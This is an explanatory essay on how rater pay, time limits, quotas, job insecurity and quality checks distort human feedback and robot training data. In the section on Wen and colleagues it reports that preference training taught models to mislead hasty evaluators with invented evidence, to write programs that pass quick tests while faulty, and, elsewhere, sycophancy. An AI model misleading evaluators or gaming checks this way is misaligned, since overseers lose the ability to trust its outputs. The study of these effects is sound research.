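Raters can see an answer's length at a glance, and a longer answer can give the impression of more work. It also takes longer to check, so a rater is more likely to run out of time before finding its mistakes. Confident wording makes checking seem unnecessary. A rater may look up a dose that is "probably" 10 milligrams but accept the same dose stated flatly. Agreement also saves effort, because a rater has little to look up when an answer matches what they already believe. A model trained on ratings that favor agreement may learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

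All three shortcuts have some support in earlier research. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are wordy (Kabir and colleagues, 2023), assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023) or sycophantic (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference optimization with a separate reward model. Sharma and colleagues found increased sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful. But they instructed the model to deceive in their tests on people, so those tests don't show that ordinary training made it misleading.

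A shortcut that raters share can do more damage than random clicking. Suppose that answer A is short and correct, and answer B is long and contains an error. In each minute of checking, a rater has a 20 percent chance of finding the error. Raters who find it choose A 95 percent of the time. Those who run out of time choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time, and A only 30 percent. If c is the share of raters who find the error, A's share of the choices is

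0.95c + 0.30(1 − c)

The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the difference in reward that training would learn.

| Time limit | Raters who find the error | Choices of A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 43% | −0.28 |
| 3 minutes | 49% | 62% | 0.48 |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% | 1.99 |

If raters who ran out of time clicked at random instead of using the shortcut, A would still win 59 percent of comparisons under the one-minute limit. When they use the shortcut, the ranking reverses if fewer than about 31 percent of raters find the error.

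The numbers are invented, and the real harm from haste may be smaller. In the planet search, people paid per graph worked much faster than people paid per minute but found only slightly fewer dips. A developer could measure the effect on its own task by randomly assigning raters one, three or ten minutes to judge the same pairs of answers.

### Length as a substitute for quality

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the benefit of preference optimization came from answer length alone. They trained small Llama models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. In RLCD, a language model had written one answer when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful, and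 the first was automatically counted as better, without human judgment.

Training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average RLCD answer from 59 to 94. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT. On RLCD, 27 percent remained, and on Stack, where answers had been close to the maximum length from the start, 53 percent did.

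The researchers also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained with this rule beat the original model in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for the one trained with the learned reward model. On RLCD, the length rule reached 64 percent and the learned reward model 63.

Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored longer answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those answers won only 48 percent of the time, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on the length rule.

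The preferences in all three collections favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. On WebGPT, reward correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. Most of what the original model learned from the annotators seems to have been a preference for longer answers. This is experimental evidence for the third premise, because the researchers changed the data and the reward and measured what the models learned.

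Nobody varied how much time the annotators had, so we can't tell whether haste contributed to the bias toward length. The other two datasets suggest that the bias can arise without haste. StackExchange voters had no employer timing them, and RLCD had no human raters, yet its reward model also favored length, with a correlation of 0.67. Balancing the RLCD data barely reduced that correlation. A company that gave its raters more time might therefore still get a long-winded model.

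### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference optimization makes a model more accurate or only more persuasive. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge the output for a reading question and ten minutes to judge a program.

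These time limits applied only to the people who tested the models, not to those whose judgments trained them. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit, and another on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

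The testers were 35 experienced readers from Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each was produced before or after training. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be careful.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Testers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
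|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluators without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The testers approved more outputs after training, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the testers were wrong more than half the time.

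A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The testers had three minutes, so they had to skim and rely on the model's argument. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

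Every tester on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show how many more errors they would have caught with extra time. It also gives no evidence that raters must be hurried for a model to learn this behavior, since the largest rise in the testers' error rate followed training on judgments made without a time limit.

The programming result is more relevant to raters' shortcuts. Before training, Wen and colleagues found that the students checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, which included no large numbers or complicated text. The two-test reward imitated these checks. It correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between students. Training with this reward made the model better at passing quick checks.

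This is experimental evidence for the third premise, though an automatic rule replaced the raters. If a deadline makes people test less, training could exploit that in the same way, but nobody varied the students' time to see whether they would have tested more. The result also bears on the second premise, because a reviewer with ten minutes would let more of the trained model's faulty programs through. The problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and running all of them would have exposed many of the faults without taking up anyone's time, but the long reading passages had no such automatic check.

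The models had about seven billion parameters and are now well out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. But the difference between being correct and looking correct to a hurried person does not depend on model size.

### Tesla's quotas and timers

Workers who film movements to train Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, must produce at least four hours of usable footage in each eight-hour shift, according to Futurism's *Optimus Subprime*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation. They wear a helmet with five cameras and a backpack weighing up to 40 pounds, and some wipe tables for weeks before moving on to another task. eWeek's *Tesla’s Robot Optimus Has a New Training Strategy* (2025) explains that Tesla switched from motion-capture suits and headsets to cameras in 2025. The quota therefore applies to filmed movements, not teleoperation.

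How demanding it is to produce four usable hours of footage depends on how much passes review. If 90% passes, workers need to film for about four and a half hours. If only half passes, as at Objectways, they need to film for the whole shift, with no time to put down the backpack or set up the next task.

The same quota would be harder to meet with teleoperation. In *FieldGen*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) timed a two-hour teleoperation session and found that the robot was recording for only 27 percent of it. At that rate, an eight-hour shift yields about two hours and 10 minutes of recordings before any review. Chen, the trainer in Hubei, produces about three and a half usable hours, but would still miss the quota.

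Like Xiao Sun's employer, Tesla counts recording time, so workers gain nothing by working faster. But the quota rewards movements that are sure to pass review, so workers have a reason to repeat familiar motions instead of trying new ones. Developers can speed up slow recordings with software, but that doesn't add any variety that workers left out. It is unknown whether Tesla's workers respond this way. The first premise remains an inference here, because testing it would require comparing footage made under different quotas.

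Tesla also times the people who label video from its cars. Al-Sibai's *The Tesla Workers Dealing With Autopilot Data Are Treated So Strangely* summarizes another Business Insider report, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. One program measures how long labelers spend on each clip, and taking too long can lead to a poor performance rating. A second program tracks keystrokes and how long the labeling software is open.

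Workers in the second program have to log between five and seven and a half hours per shift. Six of them said that falling even five minutes short could lead to discipline, and that doing so three times in six months meant dismissal.

The first of these two timers discourages a second look at an unclear clip, and the second may discourage stopping to think, because someone who studies a frame without typing can look idle. The safest way to satisfy both is to keep clicking at a steady pace, whether or not the labels are right. The workers' accounts make this plausible, but they include no figures on label accuracy.

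### Discomfort and repetition

The Maniformer team measured how long operators could work before reporting discomfort, in nine sessions with each type of display. According to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, operators lasted about 62 minutes on average with an ordinary screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a virtual-reality headset. The team excluded two unusually short sessions with the 3D screen, and two with the headset that ended after 3 and 8 minutes. Including them lowers the averages to about 54 minutes for the 3D screen and 16 for the headset.

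The headset's disadvantage is large either way, but discomfort does not necessarily produce bad data, and the team did not compare recordings from before and after operators began to feel unwell. An operator with motion sickness might turn and lean less, because the view in the headset follows the head. The recordings would then lose the searching movements that taught the robot which arm to use.

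The team recommends screens for long sessions at one station and headsets for tasks that involve looking around. As a compromise, it suggests a screen that shows only what the robot's cameras see. Operators still have to search for objects, so the data includes the search, but they don't have to wear a headset.

Tired operators may also become repetitive. Wang and colleagues state that operators suffer mental fatigue in long sessions and fall into stereotyped movements even when told to vary them. They don't measure this, and they have an interest in the claim because their paper presents a way to replace much of teleoperation with automatic movement.

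The researchers measured how repetitive data affected a policy. In one set of teleoperated demonstrations, the robot's gripper always started and ended in the same position. In another, the starting position varied. The researchers divided the workspace into small cubes and found that the movements in the first set passed through 9 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for the second.

They trained two kinds of policy on equal amounts of data from each set and tested them with the object in different places. Neither policy succeeded in any trial after training on the repetitive set. After training on the more varied set, one succeeded in 66.7 percent of trials and the other in 41.7 percent.

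This supports the third premise because the researchers controlled how repetitive the data was, and policies trained on more repetitive data performed worse. But the repetition came from the instructions, not from fatigue. Testing whether fatigue has the same effect would require recording the same operators over a full shift, measuring whether their movements became more alike, and training one policy on the early recordings and another on the late ones.

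Fatigue has to be measured within shifts, because operators also improve with practice. In Maniformer's records, six people went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Comparing their first month with their second would show rapid progress, even if all six got worse every afternoon.

### When one judgment affects the next

Ratings can also change during a session for reasons unrelated to tiredness. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn analyzed three datasets from online workers and found that judgments depended partly on the preceding items. After giving one label, a worker could become more or less likely to give it again. In rating tasks, a poor item could push the next score up or down.

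A mediocre answer may seem good to a rater who has just read a terrible one. If a developer later compares answers by score, the mediocre one may beat a better answer that followed an excellent one. When every rater sees the answers in the same order, the bias is systematic. Giving each rater a different random order turns most of it into random error.

Showing each rater the answers in a different random order spreads the effects of fatigue evenly, so that no answer gets only tired raters, though it does not prevent fatigue. It also lets a developer measure how scores drift over a session, because some people will have judged a given answer in their first ten minutes and others in their last. Any consistent difference between the two groups' scores must come from when they judged it.

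## Quality checks and what they let through

A hurried rating or a careless grasp affects a trained system only if it passes the checks between recording and training. The second premise is that work changed by incentives and labor conditions does pass them. Four kinds of check are common, and each lets workers neglect some part of the task without being caught.

| Check | What it detects | What a worker can neglect |
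|---|---|---|
| Gold questions: tasks with known answers, hidden among ordinary ones | Random clicking, unread instructions, missing knowledge | Hard or debatable tasks, which have no certain answer to test against |
| Agreement: comparison with other workers' answers to the same task | Random clicking, one person's odd mistakes | Anything that most coworkers neglect too |
| Human review: a person inspects finished work | Visible failures, such as a spill or an irrelevant answer | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to examine |
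| Automatic motion scores: software measures the recorded movement | Jerky motion, stalls, a gripper that keeps opening and closing | Useful steps that the software doesn't measure, such as looking before reaching |

### How many gold questions it takes

Suppose a careful rater is right 95 percent of the time and a careless one 80 percent. Each completes a batch with n gold questions, and the company accepts the batch if at least k of those answers are correct. A rater with accuracy p passes with probability

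P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are correct. With five gold questions and a pass mark of four, the careless rater passes 74 percent of the time and the careful one 98 percent. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, the figures are 21 and 92 percent.

The five-question test barely improves the data. If half the workforce is careless, 12.5 percent of all answers are wrong before any check. That share falls to 11.4 percent in batches that pass the five-question test and to 7.7 percent in batches that pass the 20-question test. But the longer test rejects one in 13 batches from careful workers, and in a batch of 100 tasks, the company pays for 20 answers it already knew.

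These figures assume that people are equally accurate on gold questions and ordinary ones, which is optimistic. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold questions whose answers are certain and which resemble the rest of the work. These two requirements conflict when much of the work is debatable. A rater who reads the easy pairs properly but picks the longer answer in every difficult pair could pass the gold questions indefinitely.

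Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of gold question on 90 people, who judged which of two chatbot answers was safer. Each person saw nine pairs, two of them gold, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold pairs right. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. The researchers had chosen these questions because a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty. The other half saw the same gold pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

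People who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2 percent of the remaining pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. For the hidden instructions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent, so passing them was a weaker sign of how well a person did on the rest of the work. One instruction was to select advice on humiliating an ex-partner online, so anyone who judged by safety, as the task required, failed. Hidden instructions of this sort accounted for most of Juzek and Ward's many exclusions.

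The experiment is small, with only seven ordinary pairs per person. It is relevant to the second premise because the researchers varied the check. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone.

### Effort that settles near the pass mark

Assuming a fixed accuracy of 80 or 95 percent also leaves out the possibility that workers adjust to the test. Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which the company first announces a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark. The worker then chooses a level of effort, θ, that the company cannot observe. In one version, θ is the share of questions a rater really considers, and the rater answers the rest at random.

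The worker chooses an effort level θ to maximize the average of G(w) − E(θ), where w is the pay, G(w) is what the pay is worth to the worker, and E(θ) is the burden of that effort, which rises faster as effort increases. The company wants μ(θ) − w to be large, where μ(θ) is the value of the data. It estimates θ from the n gold answers and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

If workers' effort stayed the same, the chance of misjudging a worker would fall exponentially as the company added gold questions. But a longer test also lets workers predict more precisely how careless they can be and still pass. Suppose raters earn a $10 bonus for scoring at least 90 percent. With 20 gold questions, a rater who relaxes from 95 to 93 percent accuracy lowers the chance of a bonus from 92 to 84 percent, an average loss of about 86 cents. With 200 questions, the chance falls only from 99.9 to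 96 percent, a loss of about 41 cents. If the saved effort is worth 60 cents to the rater, relaxing is worthwhile only on the longer test.

The long test would still exclude almost every rater who is 80 percent accurate. But it lowers good raters' accuracy toward the pass mark, so the company has to raise the mark to keep them at 95 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove that even the best combination of bonus and pass mark leaves the company worse off than if it could see effort directly. With n gold questions, this loss shrinks in the worst case only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so halving it takes roughly three or four times as many questions. The loss arises because workers dislike risk. A careful worker sometimes misses the bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay extra to make the job acceptable. In the model, one gold question would be enough for a worker indifferent to risk,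 provided enough pay depended on it.

The theorem concerns the first two premises together. It predicts that a check changes how workers behave and that any remaining carelessness is the kind the check doesn't catch. Like Holmström and Milgrom's result on unmeasured effort, the theorem depends on assumptions about workers. The experiment with 90 people didn't test the theorem.

### Why agreement rewards guessing

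Many tasks have no known answer, so companies ask several people and compare their responses. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. In practice, the gain can be smaller. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters compare summaries for OpenAI. A majority of three matched the researchers' choices 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. The researchers usually paid for only one judgment per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

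Voting does not correct mistakes that raters share. The hurried raters described earlier choose the longer of two answers 70 percent of the time. If the shorter answer is correct, one rater is wrong 70 percent of the time, a majority of three 78 percent, and a majority of five 84 percent.

Paying raters to agree with each other makes this worse. Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen coworker, and 70% of coworkers pick the longer of two answers. A rater who has checked the facts and picks the shorter one earns 30 cents on average, while picking the longer one earns 70 cents. Whatever raters believe, they earn the most by picking the answer that most coworkers are likely to pick.

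Raters can coordinate this way without talking to each other, because everyone can see which answer is longer or sounds more confident. If most raters are careful, the correct answer is also the best guess about what the others will choose, and the scheme works well. It is least reliable when a deadline has pushed the whole workforce toward the same shortcut. All this follows from the payment rule, but finding out how many raters actually reason this way would take data.

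Agreement checks can also remove judgments that aren't mistakes. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) object to treating all disagreement as error. Some raters value brevity and others warmth, so they would disagree however careful they were. The paper cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30 percent of the examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

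Majority voting understates such a split in the training data. If 70 percent of raters honestly prefer answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.85. If the company first replaces each set of five judgments with the majority label, A wins 84 percent of the labels and the difference rises to 1.64. The trained model would favor A as if only 16 percent of raters had preferred the other answer.

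Xu and colleagues want companies to recruit more varied raters and publish each person's judgments, as HelpSteer2 later did. That would preserve the disagreements among raters, but a developer who fits a single reward model to all the judgments would still train the AI system toward the majority's taste. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that legitimate disagreement is difficult to tell from error in practice.

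When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, their reward model did not improve. Those raters may have supplied useful information, or the loss of data may have cancelled the benefit of removing their errors. Including judgments that raters made with low confidence also worked better than omitting them.

### Scoring a robot's movements

A person reviewing robot recordings can easily spot a dropped cup, but strained or wasteful movements are harder to see on video. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues at Siemens describe a recording in which a humanoid robot successfully passed an object between its hands. The joint data showed that both arms were close to the limits of their reach, which was not evident from the video.

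Their system reviews each recording as soon as it ends and tells the operator what to change. Software computes four measures:

- Jerkiness is log[(T³/v²) ∫ jerk² dt], where T is the duration and v the highest speed.
- Stalling is the share of time steps in which the operator's commands are close to zero.
- Gripper chatter is the number of times per second that the gripper switches between open and closed.
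- Saturation is the share of commands close to the limits of the robot's range.

A weighted average turns these into a score from 0 to 10. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, estimates how far the task has progressed from a frame taken every 2.5 seconds. A second model combines the results into advice, such as gripping an object at its far end to leave room for the other hand.

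The score does not directly penalize slow work. If an operator makes the same movement at half the speed, the jerkiness value stays the same, because the formula cancels out changes of tempo, and gripper chatter per second falls by half. The stalling threshold is calculated from the recording itself, so someone who is slow throughout may not cross it. An employer that pays by the minute, as Xiao Sun's did, could therefore see excellent scores on recordings that operators had stretched out.

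Narayanan and colleagues first tested the system on 100 recordings of a robot putting a cylinder into a box. Experts judged that 72 had succeeded and 28 had failed. The system flagged 26 recordings as failures, 24 of them correctly. It missed four failures, so filtering cut the share of failures in the data from 28 percent to about 5 percent. In most of the missed failures, the camera's view was partly blocked or progress was hard to judge from the images.

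This is evidence on the second premise, but it mainly concerns whether the task succeeded. The comparison of finer faults, such as stalls and unstable grasps, was only qualitative. The system was also slower than an expert, who needed 15 seconds per recording. It needed 43 seconds, or about 20 if it started before the recording ended, so it would save a company reviewers' wages more than time.

The feedback pilot had only three novice operators. On the task of passing an object between hands, one operator received feedback and two did not, and each made 30 attempts. The operator with feedback succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, and the other two in 67 and 53 percent. The operator with feedback was slower than one of the others, at 51 seconds compared with 45.

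One person's results could reflect talent rather than feedback. The pilot also defined success as three or fewer errors and relied on the system to identify them, so an operator who followed the system's advice would tend to score well. Narayanan and colleagues did not train a robot on the recordings. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with the round nut is stronger evidence that feedback helps, because they assigned guidance at random and tested the resulting policies.

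### The raters who liked copied sentences

OpenAI's early work on summaries is a well-known case of a rater habit passing quality checks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the company trained a model on 60,000 choices by raters, who picked the best of four summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 percent of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. Raters still preferred its output to human-written summaries, by 96 to 4 percent on Reddit and 84 to 16 on news.

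Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. The paper suggests that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, since this is easy and lets them work quickly. Time pressure would encourage such a shortcut, but the researchers inferred the shortcut from the results and did not vary deadlines or pay.

The data company Scale AI ran the quality checks. A few trusted raters agreed on answers to create gold questions, and Scale removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters also liked copied sentences, the checks would have reinforced that preference. As the model changed during training, the gold questions began to look different from ordinary ones. Because training continued while the judgments came in, Scale sometimes identified a poor rater only after the model had learned from that person's work.

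Comparing raters with each other would not have exposed the problem. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters chose the same one 46 percent of the time, a rater and a researcher 38 percent, and two researchers 61 percent. The gap between 46 and 38 percent is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if raters shared a standard that the researchers did not use.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues got a model that wrote summaries in its own words. They had tightened the supervision of raters, but many other things differed from the main 2019 experiment:

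- Raters compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, and first wrote down what each seemed to mean before reading the post.
- They received detailed instructions, paid training with immediate corrections, regular feedback, a chat room and office hours.
- OpenAI hired through Upwork, Scale and another company, Lionbridge, kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers, and fired the weakest.
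- It paid by the hour, however many comparisons a rater completed, which may or may not have been new.
- It collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training.
- The models were much larger, and had already learned from human-written summaries before the preference training began.
- A separate network estimated future rewards during training, where the earlier system had shared one network with the policy.
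- The training data came only from selected Reddit posts, and summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, compared with up to 75 before.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Raters were choosing between two summaries, so this figure is not comparable with the 38 percent from 2019. Preference training also no longer caused wholesale copying. In the largest model, the overlap of word pairs with the post fell from 49 percent before this training to 46 percent after it.

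A comparison in the 2019 paper points to the starting model, rather than closer supervision, as the explanation. When OpenAI began preference training from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries, copied sentences fell from 71 to 6 percent on Reddit and from 98 to 30 percent on news. Raters still preferred the copying model, by 80 to 20 percent on Reddit. Changing the starting model alone had kept most of the raters' preference for copying out of the result. The formula for the ideal policy would predict this, because it multiplies the model's starting odds. This is experimental evidence on the third premise, but the effect of supervising raters more closely remains an inference.

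The raters' preference for copied sentences was also more reasonable than it first seemed. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases on Reddit, compared with 8 of 30 for a model trained only on human examples. In 2020, well-supervised raters still scored the first three sentences of a news article higher than the human-written summary (6.23 versus 5.54 out of 7). Length explained part of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

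### Answers written by chatbots

A worker who is asked to write an answer can now paste one from a chatbot. Suppose an answer earns $50 if it passes review and takes an hour to write well, while a pasted answer takes five minutes. Even if reviewers reject half of the pasted answers, the worker earns $300 an hour, and pasting pays better than writing as long as more than one in 12 passes. When workers are paid per accepted item, rejection alone is a weak deterrent, and companies have to rely on the threat of removal.

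Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Mechanical Turk a summarization task soon after chatbots became popular. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model for the task. Summarizing suits chatbots unusually well, so the rate for other tasks could have been lower.

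By the summer of 2025, the rate of chatbot use depended heavily on where researchers recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on two platforms and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They suspected chatbot use in fewer than 10 percent of responses on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Both groups received $1.25 for a survey designed to take five minutes, so pay does not explain the gap. All participants had approval ratings above 98 percent, which suggests that past approvals poorly predicted who would write their own answers.

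Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any given response came from a chatbot, so these figures are estimates. They detected no chatbot use in a Prolific group they had asked not to use AI. But they had suspected at most four of the 50 people in the comparison group of using a chatbot, and chance could explain a difference that small. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but lowered data quality. People who would otherwise have pasted an answer may have typed a poor one.

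Many ordinary checks fail against chatbots. A chatbot can follow a hidden instruction as well as a person can, and sometimes better. Agreement checks may even favor chatbot use, because workers who paste the same question into the same model tend to get similar answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, and 44 of 100 had noticed chatbot text in their data. Nearly a third of those 44 listed high similarity between workers as a warning sign, though the same similarity would have raised a score that measures quality by agreement.

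The most common signs of AI use were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work. Neither is proof, and a worker can avoid both by editing the text and waiting before submitting it. Sixty percent of researchers with more than five years' experience reported the problem. The rate was lower among less experienced researchers, so some of them had probably missed it. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without marking them. Nine of the survey's own 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

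If chatbot-written text enters a training set as human work, behavior cloning copies another model's habits instead of a person's. These studies support the first two premises for written work, because people used chatbots and some of the resulting text passed the quality checks. They do not examine what a model trained on that text learns.

### Spam in Scale AI's projects

The same problem appeared in a commercial project for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc., based on internal documents from Scale AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale ran a program called Bulba Experts that was supposed to employ specialists. The documents record complaints of gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning that chatbots had written reasoning that people were supposed to supply.

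Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them. A former review-queue manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients required, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some removed workers came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were also advised to use ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect chatbot text, although such programs are unreliable.

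Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had "clear safeguards" that removed spam before delivery (Inc., quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). This does not contradict the contractors on every point, because they mostly described what workers submitted, while Osborne described what customers received. Inc. asked whether bad data had reached Google but did not establish that it had. The workers' accounts therefore offer some support for the first premise, but the reports leave the second open for the finished data.

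Entry tests may not screen the person who ends up doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, including Scale's Outlier. A buyer may never have taken the test that the account's original owner passed.

Stricter enforcement can also penalize honest workers. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Business Insider found Scale documents open to anyone with the link. Some listed workers the company suspected of cheating, and others named people it had "mistakenly banned".

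## Job insecurity, turnover and unclear instructions

Job insecurity can change the data workers produce even if their pay and pace stay the same. Scale AI's leaked documents suggest that it banned honest workers by mistake. When a platform does this, the remaining workers have reason to fear dismissal too, and they may follow an instruction they think is wrong instead of questioning it. Secrecy about a task's purpose leaves workers guessing what the client wants, and high turnover means that many of them are still beginners.

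### Following instructions that seem wrong

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, analyzed 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 people. Most interviewees labeled images and text or rated search results, some through three online platforms in Venezuela and others for an outsourcing company in Argentina that the paper calls Alamo. The other interviewees were managers and engineers who buy such work. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, habits and tools through which power operates.

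Miceli and Posada argue that labels record the client's view of the world, because workers who see things differently cannot contest it. Clients' instructions included threats such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average when the country's minimum wage was worth about $1 a month, so a ban was a serious loss. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and a banned worker lost whatever was still in the account. One worker, Juan, lost an account despite a high accuracy score and never learned why. Juan did not ask in the platform's chat channel, believing that questions there also led to bans.

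Another worker, Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark workers wrong if they did. In a task about racism, the client told workers not to count a type of image that Miceli and Posada considered clearly antisemitic. If workers comply, a model trained on their labels learns the client's definition of racism, whatever the workers believe.

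The platforms' quality checks rewarded this compliance. Their software showed workers the same item twice to check for consistency, and compared their answers with stored answers and with the majority's. A worker who consistently applied a different definition would pass the consistency check but fail the comparison with stored answers. Some workers also wrote guides in Spanish that helped others give the majority's answer. Agreement among workers who have read the same guide is weaker evidence that their answer is right.

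These interviews support the first two premises, since fear seems to make workers compliant and compliant work passes the checks. But Miceli and Posada inferred the cause from what people told them, and they did not train a model. They found the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

Alamo, the Argentine company, paid regular salaries, yet most of its workers also said they would defer to the client when in doubt, because they thought the client knew what it was building. Their obedience may have come from trust as much as from fear. However, they were not entirely secure, because Alamo deliberately hired people with few other prospects. A cleaner test would be to put a faulty rule into a task's instructions, guarantee a random half of the workers three months' employment, and count how many in each half objected.

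### When obedience is what the developer needs

A developer could reply that it is paying for consistent obedience. Eva, who manages a data company in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that bad labels come less from laziness than from people interpreting the same requirements differently. Dean, a machine learning engineer in Germany, defined noise as whatever "doesn't fit your guidelines". If half the workers label a police car as a police car and the other half as an ordinary car, the model will give uncertain predictions for police cars, even though each worker had a sensible reason. Clear rules also raised accuracy in the experiment with building entrances, and Laux et al. want developers to test their instructions as part of setting standards for this work.

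The objection is convincing when the instructions are good, but when they are flawed, obedient workers repeat the client's mistake systematically. In one task for labeling street scenes, the client had rules for pedestrians who were walking or sitting but none for people lying on benches or on the ground. Until the client added a label for them, the most obedient workers would have left these people out most consistently.

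Workers can follow a rule and still report that it is wrong, which would give the developer both consistency and a warning. It doesn't take many complaints. Suppose 20 workers notice a mistake, and each independently reports it with probability q. The chance that the client hears about it from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

If each worker has a 10 percent chance of speaking up, the client hears about the mistake 88 percent of the time. If fear reduces that chance to 1 percent, the client hears about it only 18 percent of the time. A developer could gain a lot by making complaints slightly safer, if somebody reads them. One of the three Venezuelan platforms gave raters a box for comments, and Miceli and Posada recommend that others do the same. At Alamo, workers could raise concerns with a team leader, but their concerns rarely reached the client.

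### Guessing what a task is for

Katya, the former journalist who wrote model answers for Mercor, did not know what her project was for, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She still had a detailed idea of the work because she wrote the checklists for judging the answers. A rater who doesn't know a task's purpose has to guess what counts as a good answer.

For example, suppose a client is building an assistant for drivers and wants short answers, but doesn't tell the raters this, and 60 percent of them assume it wants thorough ones. If everyone rates according to their guess, the longer of two equally accurate answers wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer then gets a reward 0.41 higher than the shorter one. A sentence about drivers in the instructions might prevent this.

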